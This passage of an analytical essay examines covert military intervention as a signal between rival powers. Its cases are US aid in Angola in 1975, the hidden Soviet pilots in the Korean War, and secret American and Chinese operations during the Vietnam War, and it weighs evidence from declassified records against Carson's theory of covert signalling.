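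The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 9 December, when Ford and Kissinger met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in the Oval Office, is the best evidence of what each side knew. Ford said he knew in general what the Soviets were doing, and suggested a settlement in which nobody would lose face. Dobrynin answered that there were no Soviet troops in Angola. Kissinger then offered that if Moscow stopped its airlift, the United States would do the same. Dobrynin said equipment was hard to check because it could also come indirectly through Zaire, and added that he was not accusing the Americans of that.

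That remark is very strong evidence that the signal was understood. Dobrynin knew the route and let his hosts know it, but politely declined to make the charge. Kissinger warned that Washington would have to find ways "either to insulate it or match it". The National Security Archive's *Telecon* (1975) records his proposal by telephone the next day that all outside countries promise to send no more arms.

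The credibility of the signal was more doubtful. In the 40 Committee a day after that call, Brent Scowcroft, by then national security adviser, said that the president needed more money "to stay in the ball game". The members discussed lending a transport plane to support some helicopters, and William Hyland, a White House official, asked whether any of this would be militarily significant. "Nothing," Colby replied. Moscow could see the results on the ground, even though it did not hear this exchange.

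Kissinger thought the signal was getting through. On 18 December, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), he complained to Ford that Congress was about to cut off the programme just as the Soviets "begin to blink". His remark is weak evidence that the Soviets were wavering, because he was angry at Congress and had a motive to believe he had been close to success. Robb finds that Moscow showed no interest in Kissinger's proposals and increased its support for the MPLA.

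The Senate then cut off the money by passing Senator John Tunney's amendment to the defence budget. News of South Africa's part in the war had done much to weaken support for the operation, since it made the administration look like an ally of apartheid. In January 1976 Kissinger told the Soviet leaders in Moscow that the United States could never accept 8,000 Cuban troops in Angola. Leonid Brezhnev gave no definite answer about whether they would leave, according to the excerpt published by the History and Public Policy Program. In a telephone call that month, released by the National Security Archive, Kissinger wondered aloud to Scowcroft whether they should have started the operation at all.

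These records clearly show two of the three sources of credibility. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, and Colby had both warned Ford in June that Moscow would match any American increase, so he knowingly risked counter-escalation. He also took a political risk, since Kissinger had told him that State Department officials were passionately opposed, that the story would leak, and that the head of the Africa bureau would resign. Robb writes that the administration meant to keep the operation from Senate overseers, which would make the political risk look even greater, but other records contradict him. The State Department's *SFRC – Angola* (1975), a letter of 24 July, mentions that the CIA had already briefed some members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and in August Colby reported only a little questioning from Congress.

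The unrecoverable spending, by contrast, was trivial for a superpower. The domestic opposition that made Ford's decision look brave also made it likely that somebody would reverse it. A Soviet analyst could have concluded that Ford was resolute but the United States wasn't, and the second conclusion mattered more in deciding whether to keep flying Cubans to Angola.

### How far should one act move an estimate?

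Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes the dispute about such signals easier to follow. The numbers here are made up for illustration.

Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is resolute about some distant country. Suppose it also thinks that a resolute government would intervene there covertly 80% of the time, and an irresolute one 20% of the time. In 100 such situations, Moscow would expect 30 resolute governments, 24 of which intervene covertly, and 70 irresolute ones, 14 of which do. Resolute governments would then account for 24 of the 38 covert interventions, so when Moscow detects one, its estimate should rise from 30% to about 63%.

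The updated estimate depends on the ratio between the 80% and the 20%, and the cost of the act matters only through its effect on that ratio. If irresolute governments also intervened 80% of the time, the estimate would stay at 30%, however much the programme cost. The $25 million spent in Angola was therefore weak evidence of resolve, because a government that cared only slightly about Angola could have paid it too.

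### Does choosing secrecy reveal weakness?

In *Article Review 76*, a generally favourable assessment of *Covert Communication*, O'Rourke (2017) argues that each of the three sources of credibility could equally suggest a lack of resolve. Covert interventions do sink costs, but they are cheaper than open ones, and the government does not have to account for the money in public. They do risk escalation, but Carson himself argues elsewhere that states choose covertness to reduce that risk. And a leader who hides an operation from voters may be showing fear of them, which suggests that the leader would give up once the story came out. In her view, covert action has all three sources of credibility, but less of each than overt action would have. A rival might therefore ask why the government did not do more.

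The same formula can express her objection. Suppose the starting estimate is still 30%, but resolute governments usually intervene openly and choose covert means only 30% of the time, while irresolute governments choose them 60% of the time. Now 9 of the 30 resolute governments and 42 of the 70 irresolute ones intervene covertly. The same observation should now lower Moscow's estimate instead of raising it, to 9/51, or about 18%.

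Carson and Yarhi-Milo anticipate this objection and answer that covert action should be compared with overt action only when overt action was a realistic option. If domestic opposition or something else has ruled out overt action, observers will compare the covert programme with diplomacy or with doing nothing.

To complete the example, suppose resolute governments intervene openly 60% of the time and do nothing 10% of the time, while irresolute ones intervene openly 5% of the time and do nothing 35% of the time. If Moscow saw no intervention, its estimate would fall to about 11%. Covert action, at 18%, therefore signals less resolve than open intervention but more than inaction. Now suppose open intervention becomes impossible, and every government that would have chosen it intervenes covertly instead. Then 90% of resolute governments and 65% of irresolute ones act covertly, and seeing covert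 action raises Moscow's estimate to about 37%.

| What Moscow assumes | Resolute governments acting covertly | Irresolute governments acting covertly | Moscow's estimate afterwards (30% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irresolute governments mostly stay out | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Resolute governments mostly go in openly | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| As in the row above, but nobody can go in openly | 90% | 65% | 37% |

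With these numbers, ruling out the overt option means that a secret intervention no longer suggests weakness, but it is still only a faint sign of strength. For the signal to be strong, irresolute governments must also stay out. The paper's answer does not guarantee that, so the costs must be large enough to deter them.

O'Rourke then asks what "constrained" means. In some Cold War operations, such as those against the Soviet Union or its Eastern European allies, Washington immediately ruled out open force because it might have started a world war. She accepts that observers would disregard the overt option in those cases, but argues that most American covert interventions were different. In Guatemala in 1954 and in Chile, officials believed that an invasion was more likely to succeed, but they chose covert means because the stakes did not justify sending troops. She asks how serious an option's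 drawbacks must be before a government can be said not to have that option.

This matters because a leader who is unwilling to accept the consequences of open intervention is, by definition, irresolute. If "constrained" includes leaders who weighed those consequences and decided against intervening openly, the paper's answer takes for granted the resolve that the rival is trying to assess.

Angola is an ambiguous case. After Vietnam, Moscow could see that Congress was very unlikely to agree to send troops to Africa, so it had good reason to compare the covert aid with inaction rather than with sending troops. But the Ford Presidential Library's *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975), written for the meeting of 27 June at which he argued for doing more, describe American interests in Angola as "important but by no means vital". Ford might not have sent an army even if Congress had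 been friendlier, and Moscow had no way to observe what he would have done in that case.

The reason a leader cannot act openly also matters. If voters would revolt against open action, observers may doubt that the president can keep acting covertly for long. Fear of a world war raises less doubt, because both superpowers share it and neither expects it to disappear. A covert operation kept secret for fear of a world war should therefore be more convincing than one carried out in defiance of Congress, although Carson and Yarhi-Milo treat both constraints as reasons to disregard the overt option.

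In Slantchev's model of a crisis, a strong state may deliberately look weak, so the lack of a costly signal is not clear evidence of weakness. China's hidden build-up in 1950 fits that pattern. If resolute governments sometimes hold back on purpose, the 30% in the second row of the table should be higher, and O'Rourke's objection is weaker. But this also makes every quiet act more ambiguous, which doesn't help a government that wants its rival to recognise its resolve.

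Perhaps the problem is dividing governments into resolute and irresolute. According to Lawfare's review of his book, Carson has described covertness as mixing moderate resolve with moderate restraint. On that reading, Moscow would infer from a covert programme that Washington cares more than a bystander but less than a government ready to invade. That signal is believable and often useful, but Kissinger wanted much more from Angola. He wanted African governments and the Soviet leadership to conclude that the United States would resist Soviet advances in general.

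Carson and Yarhi-Milo allow for messages of different breadth, from a willingness to stand firm in one country to a general disposition to do so anywhere. O'Rourke doubts that covert aid can carry the broader messages. She finds the case studies somewhat circular, because a covert intervention seems mainly to communicate that the state was willing to intervene covertly. She asks how it could show that the state would also do something else, such as fight in the open, and there is no answer to this in the Angolan records.

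This theory is also in tension with Carson's own work on escalation. A covert act is credible partly because it risks a violent response, but collusion reduces that risk, as Carson told E-International Relations. As rivals get better at colluding, covert intervention should become safer and less informative. Both theories can be right only if a good deal of risk remains after both sides have done their best to limit it.

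### When the rival can give way unseen

A signal can work without being very convincing if giving in would do the rival little harm. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) shows this with a formal model of a crisis in which both the government that makes a threat and the government that receives it have domestic audiences. A private threat is less credible than a public one, but it can be equally effective at making the rival give in, because secrecy lets the rival's leader do so without being punished at home. Kurizaki illustrates this with the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada.

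A much simpler calculation than his illustrates the idea. Suppose the target would lose 100 in a war and 20 by giving up the disputed territory, plus another 30 from its leaders' humiliation if it gave up the territory in public. If the target resists, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the other side will fight. It should therefore give in to a private threat if it puts that chance above 20%, but to a public threat only if it puts the chance above 50%. If we treat resolve as willingness to fight, the estimate of 37% in the third row of the table would be high enough for a private threat to work, but not a public one. The estimate in the second row would be too low for either.

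Kurizaki's argument is about threats, and covert aid becomes a threat only when someone attaches a demand to it, as Kissinger did in the Oval Office. Ford's phrase about nobody losing face suggests that he hoped for the kind of quiet exit Kurizaki describes. But by December 1975, Moscow could not have abandoned the MPLA quietly. Thousands of Cubans were in Angola, Washington had been publicising Soviet arms shipments abroad for months, and Dobrynin said that almost half the world's governments had already recognised one side.

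*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that a state can sometimes reassure others simply by cooperating in public, contrary to the usual view that this means little because a hostile state can do the same. A hostile state also has to hide its plans, which is difficult because officials must discuss them and those conversations may leak. To prevent leaks, the government must watch its own staff and restrict who talks to whom, which makes the policy worse. So when a government whose internal discussions are hard to conceal shows no sign of hostility, others have some reason to be reassured. The paper illustrates this with German behaviour in the July Crisis of 1914.

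Their model concerns reassurance and doesn't directly cover resolve, but Angola shows the kind of handicaps they have in mind. Kissinger tried to keep objectors in his department out of the operation, and on Robb's account officials there delayed the money for Zaire. The ban on CIA personnel inside the country left the agency dependent on mercenaries of uneven quality.

The model also complicates Carson's claim that a rival can read the trouble a government takes over secrecy as a sign of restraint. In Yoder and Spaniel's model, a state hides its actions because it is hostile and hopes to get away with them. Whether discovering a hidden programme should calm or alarm a rival therefore depends on whether the rival believes it was meant to find out. Kissinger's remarks to Ford on 18 July fit the more alarming reading. He said that he promoted détente, the relaxation of tension with Moscow,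 so that he could be tough, and he thought the Soviets would keep their heads down as long as they believed in it.

O'Rourke raises the same difficulty when she asks how anyone can tell that a covert act is a signal, given the many other reasons governments have for secrecy. Whether the act was meant as a signal may not matter much for judging resolve, because a rival can learn from an act that nobody meant it to see, and may even trust it more for that reason. But such an act doesn't convey an offer. If Washington wants Moscow to understand that the aid will stop when the airlift stops, it has to tell the ambassador.

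## Why did Washington keep quiet about the Soviet pilots in Korea?

By October 1950 North Korea was losing the war, and its leader, Kim Il Sung, was asking China to send its army. China had plenty of soldiers but hardly any air force. Stalin had promised Mao Zedong that the Soviet Union would handle the air war, but he had changed his mind by 10 October, according to *The Russians in MiG Alley* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991), which draws on accounts that Soviet veterans had begun to publish. He feared American bombers and did not want to give Washington a pretext for a nuclear attack. He even ordered Soviet advisers to leave North Korean divisions so the enemy could not capture them.

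Stalin settled for a smaller commitment. Chinese troops and supplies had to cross the bridges over the Yalu River, on the border between China and North Korea, and only the Soviet Union could defend those bridges from the air. The 64th Fighter Aviation Corps did the fighting. Its commander reported (Soviet Air Forces, 1953) that in November 1950 its first units were ordered to protect the bridges, the airfields around the Chinese border town of Antung, a power station and the industry of north-east China. Once the Chinese army had advanced, they also had to cover North Korean supply routes to a depth of 75 kilometres.

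The pilots flew the MiG-15, a new jet that outclassed most American fighters until the F-86 Sabre arrived. Their commanders tried to hide that they were Soviet. According to the magazine, the aircraft had North Korean markings and the pilots wore North Korean uniforms, but the historian Kathryn Weathersby says in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III* that the markings and uniforms were Chinese. The pilots had orders to speak Korean on the radio, but hardly any knew the language, so they carried a list of common messages spelled out in Cyrillic. They also had orders not to fly over the Yellow Sea or UN-held territory.

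Most of this concealment failed in combat. Soviet pilots couldn't keep to phonetic Korean while fighting Sabres, and American pilots soon heard Russian on the radio. They also saw European faces in cockpits and under parachutes, as Lineer (1993) records in *Evolution of Cold War Rules of Engagement*, a US Army thesis. Soviet officers gradually relaxed the rules, and later in the war many of the MiGs carried Soviet insignia.

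The ban on flying over UN-held territory stayed in place because it kept the Americans from capturing a Soviet pilot. In May 1951, Lieutenant Yevgeny Stelmakh came down in UN-held territory after attacking B-29 bombers, and he shot himself to avoid capture.

Carson's theory is about interventions that the rival is likely to detect, and Stalin may not have expected Washington to detect this one. The magazine guessed that he thought he could keep the aircrews secret, though little was known about his planning when the article was published. If so, the Soviet role in the air war began as an ordinary secret that failed. Later Soviet conduct fits Carson's theory better, because commanders gave up the disguises that could fool only enemy airmen but kept the rule that prevented Washington from getting a prisoner to show the world.

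### How many men, and how many aircraft?

Estimates of Soviet personnel differ mainly because some cover the whole war and others cover a single point in time. In the Goddard roundtable, Schuessler cites Carson's book for a figure of 40,000 to 70,000 over the whole war. That total is high because Moscow rotated its units, sending at least twelve air divisions in turn. Many of these people operated guns, searchlights and radar and never flew. According to Lineer, General Georgi Lobov, who had commanded the corps, put its strength at about 26,000 at any one time.

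The CIA estimated that as many as 30,000 Russians were "physically involved", in a passage Winter-Levy quotes, which is close to Lobov's figure. In 1953 American officials agreed on lower numbers, up to 20,000 in the summer of 1951 and up to 10,000 in May 1953. But they counted only troops in Korea itself, and the fighters flew from Manchuria, on the Chinese side of the Yalu. The CIA also believed that Russians were flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions. This matches the corps's own report quite well. The corps had only about 60 crews available for combat until June 1951, and 120 to 150 after that.

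The figures for aircraft are much harder to reconcile. The corps claimed to have shot down 1,097 and admitted losing 319, along with 110 pilots. The US Air Force acknowledged only 139 losses in air combat, 121 fighters and 18 bombers. The American figure leaves out other services, allied air forces, and aircraft lost to ground fire or accidents, but these omissions cannot explain most of the gap. By January 1952 the corps had already claimed 48 B-29 bombers. The magazine blames a Soviet tendency to accept pilots' claims without checking them.

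American claims may be inflated too. Sabre pilots reported destroying 792 MiGs, but Chinese and North Korean pilots also flew MiGs, so Soviet losses alone can't show whether that count is too high. Whatever the true losses, Soviet commanders evidently believed they had destroyed about a thousand enemy aircraft without starting a wider war.

### What American intelligence knew

In October 1950 the CIA did not expect Soviet forces to fight. Its estimate for President Truman's meeting with General MacArthur at Wake Island, quoted by Lineer, was that Soviet leaders would intervene only if they had decided "to precipitate a global war at this time".

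Less than six months later, in the CIA's digest of 30 March 1951, analysts reported the first evidence of Soviet pilots that they considered acceptable. Air Force listeners had picked up aircraft and ground controllers talking in "excellent Russian", and the exchanges were too urgent to be training. The analysts concluded that Moscow would probably limit itself to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines, although by October's reasoning the pilots' presence should have meant that it had chosen a world war.

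The evidence became very detailed. In its digest of 20 November 1951, the CIA recorded the arrival of 36 more "Soviet" MiGs at Antung and stated as fact that Soviet personnel had been flying combat missions from there since the spring. By February 1952 it had traced an air defence commander of the Soviet 5th Fleet from his naval base to Antung. Four months later, CIA analysts (1952) counted at least nine Soviet fighter units in Manchuria. Eavesdroppers on the radio traffic could sometimes follow a single fight. In July 1952, the CIA reported, a Russian controller told a Russian pilot that "the pigeons", meaning North Korean jets, were chasing some Sabres and that he should join in.

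In a joint estimate agreed on 28 July 1952, the CIA's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, the intelligence agencies wrote that Soviet airmen seemed to be doing so much of the flying that the UN and the Soviet Union were already fighting "a de facto air war". Winter-Levy places the phrase in memos from late 1951 and early 1952, so it may have circulated for some months before the estimate.

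Estimates of this kind went to the president, cabinet-level officials and the National Security Council. The distribution list for the previous estimate, the CIA's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea Through Mid-1952*, has 13 recipients, including the FBI and the Munitions Board. A good part of the American government therefore knew about the Soviet pilots, and pilots also knew from what they heard on their radios.

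### What officials told the public

In public, American officials talked about China. After a visit to the Far East, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, announced that Communist China had become one of the world's major air powers. His statement was misleading because he didn't say who was flying many of the aircraft, but a writer in The Washington Times (2003) is a little unfair to accuse him of taking "gross liberties with the truth". China did acquire one of the world's largest air forces during the war, and even the secret estimate of July 1952 included Soviet units in its count of Chinese air strength.

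Lineer describes a clash in November 1952 in which unmarked MiGs from a Soviet base near Vladivostok attacked an American naval task force. Fighters from the carrier *Oriskany* shot one down, and the government disclosed nothing. In January 1953 the Psychological Strategy Board, which coordinated American propaganda, asked to add Russian-language broadcasts and leaflets to a programme that encouraged enemy soldiers to defect. According to Lineer, the request failed because people could infer from the Russian-language material that Americans were fighting Soviet forces.

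This caution had limits. By April the UN Command was offering a cash reward to any MiG pilot who defected, and broadcasting the offer in Russian. But when American prisoners came home that spring and described Soviet airmen taking off from a field near their camp, officials classified their accounts. Minutes from November 1953 record the policy as "no unfavorable publicity concerning Soviet participation".

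### Was the motive fear of a wider war?

None of these records shows what officials thought publicity would do. The usual explanation is that Americans would have demanded war with the Soviet Union if they had known that Russians were killing American pilots. The Washington Times writer and Weathersby both say this, and Weathersby adds that Truman went along with the fiction that the Soviet pilots were Chinese to prevent such an outcry. Neither writer cites a document to support this explanation.

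Lineer writes that Truman could have disclosed the Soviet role, done nothing, or concealed it. He thinks disclosure would have caused a public fury like the one before the war with Spain in 1898. But he presents this as reasoning that officials "might have" followed, and his direct evidence for a policy of concealment dates from November 1953, when Eisenhower was president and the fighting had stopped. Winter-Levy praises the candid records that Carson found, in which American policymakers foresaw and then tracked the casualties that covert Soviet and Chinese forces inflicted. The records are good evidence of what policymakers knew, but don't by themselves show why they kept quiet.

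The documents do show that officials feared a general war. In May 1953 the National Security Council discussed expanding the war beyond Korea, and the minutes record a warning of "a probable Soviet intervention and the real possibility of a general war". Soviet pilots had been fighting Americans for two and a half years by then. The council still spoke of Soviet intervention as a future event, so it apparently did not count the secret air war as the intervention it feared.

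Officials may also have wanted to protect intelligence sources. Much of the evidence came from intercepted radio traffic, and publishing it would have shown Soviet controllers how closely the Americans were listening. But this doesn't explain why officials suppressed what former prisoners had seen, or why they turned down the leaflets.

Fear of doves is harder to rule out as a motive. Eisenhower won the 1952 election partly because he promised to go to Korea, which voters took as a pledge to end the war. News of Soviet pilots might have made people who already wanted to leave Korea want to leave faster.

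Washington also kept quiet after the danger had passed. In December 1953 the American delegate at the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge, publicly accused Soviet officers of running the camps in which prisoners of war had died, but he did not mention Soviet combat troops. An official helping to prepare the American case had noted that his colleagues were holding that information back "for rebuttal purposes". They were apparently prepared to use it if the Soviet delegate provoked them, so they can't have ruled out disclosing it after the war.

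Fear of escalation is still the most likely reason for the silence during the war. It explains why officials readily blamed Moscow for planning and supplying the war but did not say that Soviet airmen were fighting in it. However, the claim that this fear motivated Truman's own decision rests mostly on inference.

### China's "volunteers"

CIA analysts also misjudged China in October 1950, when they expected it to limit itself to "continued covert assistance". Chinese troops were already entering Korea. A CIA (1988) article recounts that the troops revealed themselves in a short attack at the end of the month, weeks before the November offensive that surprised Washington. American analysts counted 277,000 Chinese soldiers in Korea by July 1951 and 680,000 a year later, all of whom Beijing called volunteers.

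In a message that Lineer quotes, Mao wrote that China had to be prepared for the United States to declare war, even though his troops would use the title.

Beijing's label for its soldiers probably had little to do with why the United States did not declare war. Weathersby points out that American forces could not defeat the Chinese army even in North Korea, let alone in China. An attack on China might also have brought in the Soviet Union, which had signed a mutual defence treaty with Beijing in February 1950. Both considerations would have applied whatever the soldiers were called. At most, the label spared Washington from having to answer a formal Chinese declaration of war.

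### Did the size of the mission decide?

Reiter does not discuss the Soviet pilots but suggests that the military task determines what a government can hide. If so, the pilots' task suited concealment, because they could guard bridges and supply routes from bases across the border. The Soviet force was large, at 26,000, but most of it stayed well behind the front, where UN troops were unlikely to capture anyone.

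Reiter's argument works well for China, whose aims required an enormous army. It works less well for the Soviet Union, because Stalin deliberately kept the mission smaller than the war required. Zhang (2002), in *China, the Soviet Union, and the Korean War*, describes how the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, asked the Soviets to extend their air cover south to the 38th parallel. American bombing was so heavy that only 60 to 70 per cent of supplies were reaching his soldiers. The chief Soviet adviser in Beijing turned him down. Moscow also had ground troops to spare. The CIA thought in August 1951 that the Soviet Union could commit 13 to 15 divisions within two months, enough to help force the UN out of Korea.

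According to Zhang, Stalin held back because he feared a direct confrontation with the United States. If so, the fear of escalation limited the mission, which made it easy to hide, and Reiter and Carson are each describing part of the same decision. But Zhang also reports that the Soviets doubted that their air force in China could match the UN's, so Stalin may have been avoiding a defeat as well as a world war.

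Some of Stalin's apparent restraint was not his choice. In March 1951 he agreed to move two fighter divisions into North Korea if China prepared the airfields. The Chinese spent about two million days of labour on them, while UN aircraft attacked them 72 times. But when the last one was ready in late July, the airfields proved too far from the bases in China for the Soviet air force to use. American analysts watching the MiGs stay near the Yalu could easily have overestimated his restraint.

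We can't cleanly separate the two explanations using Korea alone, because the Soviet intervention was both easier to hide than China's and more dangerous to admit. A better test would be a small mission that carried little risk of a wider war, or a huge one that a government still seriously tried to hide. The size of the Soviet mission may explain why Moscow could hide it, but only Carson's explanation accounts for why Washington helped.

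### Resolve, restraint and a disappointed ally

American analysts wrote in the July 1952 estimate that Moscow believed it could add more aircraft, "under methods presently employed", without serious risk of expanding the war. They thought Soviet leaders were unlikely to send their pilots over UN-held territory, because this would carry a grave risk of global war. The analysts had correctly identified a limit that Soviet pilots were under orders to observe, although the two governments had never discussed it.

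Moscow's desire for secrecy also helped CIA analysts predict its next moves. In December 1951, when some anti-aircraft units reportedly received orders to withdraw to Manchuria, the CIA (1951) suggested that Moscow might be preparing for a ceasefire and wanted to keep inspectors from identifying these "covert participants". In June 1952, CIA analysts (1952) doubted a report that Soviet infantry and artillery were moving towards the front, because using such troops would increase the danger "that Soviet involvement could be proved". These assessments are direct evidence for Carson's claim that a rival can infer restraint from efforts to hide an intervention.

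The air war was also a fairly strong signal of resolve. The Soviet Union lost 110 pilots and kept fighting until the armistice. Its fighters made American daylight raids so dangerous that by November 1951 the CIA was reporting an "aerial no-man's land" over north-western Korea, where heavy bombers could operate only at night. A government with little resolve might have sent money, as Ford did in Angola, but would have been much less likely to accept these losses.

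The signal showed that Moscow would fight to keep its allies supplied, but not that it would risk a world war for North Korea. The July 1952 estimate concluded that it would not. A year earlier, though, the CIA had warned that if the Chinese and North Koreans faced decisive defeat, Soviet help might grow into a "de facto local war" with the United States. That gave Washington a reason not to press for total victory. It is hard to tell how much the pilots contributed to this judgement, since the treaty with China and the Soviet army in the Far East were also evidence for it.

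The limits on Soviet support that reassured the Americans also left Peng's soldiers without air cover at the front. Zhang finds that this limited support made Chinese leaders doubt whether they could rely on the Soviet Union for their security.

It is harder to know what Moscow learned about the United States. The Americans responded to their losses by sending more Sabres and bombing at night, so they were clearly not about to abandon the war. They also had a rule against crossing into Manchuria, although Lobov complained that their pilots still attacked MiGs taking off and landing there. Stalin could have taken the American silence as a wish to keep the war small, or as a sign that Truman feared his own voters. Either way, he had reason to think he could keep sending pilots.

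## What did secrecy do for the outside powers in the Vietnam War?

In Korea, the United States helped the Soviet Union keep a secret, but in the Vietnam War each outside power hid some of its own military activity. The United States fought openly for South Vietnam against communist guerrillas and the North Vietnamese army, and from 1965 it openly bombed North Vietnam. It tried to conceal its fighting in Laos and its later bombing of Cambodia. China and the Soviet Union openly supplied North Vietnam but said little or nothing in public about the men they sent there.

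### Laos and the agreement of 1962

In the early 1960s the government of Laos, which lies between Vietnam and Thailand, was fighting the Pathet Lao, a communist movement that North Vietnam supported. Fourteen countries signed an agreement at Geneva in 1962 that set up a neutral coalition government and required all foreign military personnel to leave. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Barrel Roll*, the American advisory group of about 750 people left promptly, but at most 40 of the 7,000 North Vietnamese troops went home. President Kennedy decided to respond to North Vietnam covertly.

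The Council on Foreign Relations' *Kurlantzick Chronicles the U.S. Secret War in Laos* calls the war that followed the largest covert operation in American history, and gives Joshua Kurlantzick's estimate that American bombing averaged one attack every eight minutes for nearly a decade. The CIA supported and directed guerrillas from the Hmong and other hill peoples. The U.S. Air Force's history of the campaign describes two separate wars. In the north, American aircraft helped defend the Laotian government. In the south, they attacked the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of routes North Vietnam used to move men and supplies into South Vietnam.

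President Johnson inherited this arrangement and kept it while he built up an open war in neighboring Vietnam. The Geneva agreement explains much of the difference between how he handled the two countries. Washington was supporting Laos's neutralist prime minister, Souvanna Phouma, who could hardly remain neutral if he publicly hosted an American war. Souvanna had promised that nobody would cross Laos from north to south. Benson, in *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*, cites the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, as saying that Souvanna did try to block the traffic, but in ways that would keep Laos from being drawn into the war.

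American officials also hoped to repair the agreement. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume XXVIII, Laos* describes unsuccessful attempts to reach a new settlement with Soviet help. China had endorsed the existing agreement, and in April 1964, according to Country Studies' *The Secret War*, Premier Zhou Enlai told Souvanna that Beijing still supported it and advised him to keep the Laos question separate from Vietnam. An open American campaign would have made that separation very difficult and brought an acknowledged American war to another stretch of China's border, where Carson's theory predicts secrecy.

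Poznansky's legal explanation fits Laos too, because an open intervention would have been an admitted breach of the agreement. But Washington had a fairly good excuse, since it could have said that Hanoi had broken the agreement first and that the Laotian government wanted help. So the risk of escalation probably mattered as well as the law.

The secrecy was never complete. In June 1964 the Pathet Lao shot down two American Navy jets within 48 hours, and American aircraft attacked Pathet Lao headquarters in return. As *U.S. reconnaissance jet shot down over Laos* (2009) recounts, Washington disclosed the losses and the reprisal but not that American fighter-bombers were flying combat missions for the Laotian army. Washington could announce a single reprisal and then treat it as finished, but disclosing a continuing campaign would have raised the question of whether the Geneva agreement still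 held.

Officials went to considerable trouble to protect the part they were hiding. A note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Laos to the Department of State* describes how an American-run reconnaissance team seized two Laotian fishermen who had seen one of its members and took them to South Vietnam. Ambassador William Sullivan, Unger's successor, asked the military how it would return them without putting the secret at greater risk than leaving them alone would have.

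Hanoi knew about the bombing because its own troops were being bombed. It also had physical evidence after its forces captured Site 85, a mountaintop station manned by Americans that guided aircraft bombing North Vietnam. But to make a full public case against the United States, Hanoi would have had to explain what its army was doing in Laos, and it denied that its army was there.

The Soviet Union's position was different because it had co-chaired the Geneva conference with Britain. If it had formally exposed the American breach, it would have invited questions about its ally's breach and about what it meant to do as co-chairman. This explanation relies on what the two governments stood to lose, because direct evidence of their reasoning is scarce. If it is right, fear of a wider war was only part of the reason for their silence. Each side was also protecting a secret of its own, which would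 have been a good reason to keep quiet even without that fear.

Kennedy chose secrecy well before there was a large anti-war movement, so fear of American doves cannot easily explain why it began, but it may help explain why it lasted. According to a 1970 essay in The New York Review of Books, the government sharply escalated the air war in Laos in 1969, out of reach of television crews, and President Nixon's later statement on Laos rationalized the escalation without admitting it.

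By then the war in Laos was an open secret, yet the American public took little interest. The Economist's *America's secret war in Laos* notes that more Americans died in Laos than in Cambodia, but that Cambodia caused the protests. It suggests this was partly because the press covered Cambodia more heavily, the CIA tried to cover up the war in Laos, and the Americans who died in Laos were clandestine advisers, not young draftees.

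### China's troops in North Vietnam

China and the United States both wanted to avoid fighting each other again, as they had in Korea. In 1950 China had hidden its army and sent warnings that Washington did not believe. During the Vietnam War, Chinese leaders made their warnings clearer and their preparations easier to see.

Mao was cautious at first about sending troops. *Reassessment of Beijing's economic and military aid to Hanoi's War, 1964–75* (Xiao and Zhang, 2019) reports that in June 1964 he promised North Vietnamese officers that Chinese soldiers would cross the border "as volunteers" if the Americans attacked. But after the first American air strikes that August, he criticised his general staff for being too eager to send them. Beijing instead moved units into four southern Chinese provinces, having concluded that it had put too few troops near the border early in the Korean crisis.

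In January 1965 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that his earlier remarks about sending troops had been "empty talk". Mao could expect this to reach Washington. It may have been more believable because it was an awkward thing for the self-appointed leader of world revolution to say.

The tone changed once the United States began its sustained bombing of the North in spring 1965. At a rally in Albania in March, Zhou publicly promised Hanoi all necessary assistance, including weapons. *Sino-American Relations and the Vietnam War, 1964–66* argues that Washington and Beijing used subtle public signals, and quite possibly confidential messages, to reach a tacit understanding that limited their involvement. China sent at least one such message, at the end of May, when its foreign minister, Chen Yi, asked the British chargé d'affaires in Beijing to tell the Americans that China would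 not provoke a war with them but was prepared for one, and that if they bombed China the war would have no boundaries.

The first Chinese units entered North Vietnam in June 1965. Xiao and Zhang put the total at 320,000 troops between 1965 and 1969, with a peak of 170,000. They included engineers, railway and logistics troops, and anti-aircraft gunners. According to HistoryNet, 150,000 people served in 16 anti-aircraft divisions between August 1965 and March 1969. Le Duan, the North Vietnamese party leader, had asked for volunteer pilots and fighters as well as engineers. The Chinese troops could shoot at American aircraft over North Vietnam, and their presence freed North Vietnamese soldiers to go to the South, but they weren't equipped to fight the American army there themselves.

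Beijing did not announce the deployment, but it could not have expected to hide it from American reconnaissance aircraft. The engineers had agreed to build 12 roads totalling 1,785 kilometres, and the gunners were firing at American pilots. Washington was already studying China's behaviour as a form of bargaining in the CIA's *The Sino-Vietnamese Effort to Limit American Actions in the Vietnam War*, dated 9 June 1965, the month the troops began to arrive.

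These troops made Chen Yi's warning more credible than the warnings of 1950. They were a sunk cost, because China was paying for them and losing some of them. They also tied Beijing's hands, because an American army marching north would have run into Chinese soldiers, and Mao would have found it hard to stand aside while they died. A force hidden from the Americans could not have deterred them. Keeping the troops secret from the public did not weaken the warning, and it let both governments avoid a debate about whether they were already at war.

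Chinese scholars have since published evidence of how Mao would have responded to American escalation. According to HistoryNet, if the Americans had invaded only the southern part of North Vietnam, China would have increased its aid and left the fighting to Hanoi. Mao was prepared to send combat units if the Americans invaded the northern part or began bombing targets in southern China.

Johnson never invaded North Vietnam. Fear of Chinese intervention also kept the Air Force's heavy B-52 bombers to a very limited role there for much of the war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *To Hanoi and Back*. It is hard to say how much of this restraint was due to the Chinese troops in North Vietnam. American officials remembered Korea, and might have been nearly as careful if China had massed an army only on its own side of the border.

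Washington's reasons for saying so little in public about the Chinese gunners are also partly a matter of inference. A president who announced that they were shooting down American pilots would have had to explain why he was not bombing their bases, so fear of hawks, the motive Carson proposes, is plausible. The news would also have frightened people who thought Vietnam was turning into another Korea, so either explanation could account for the silence.

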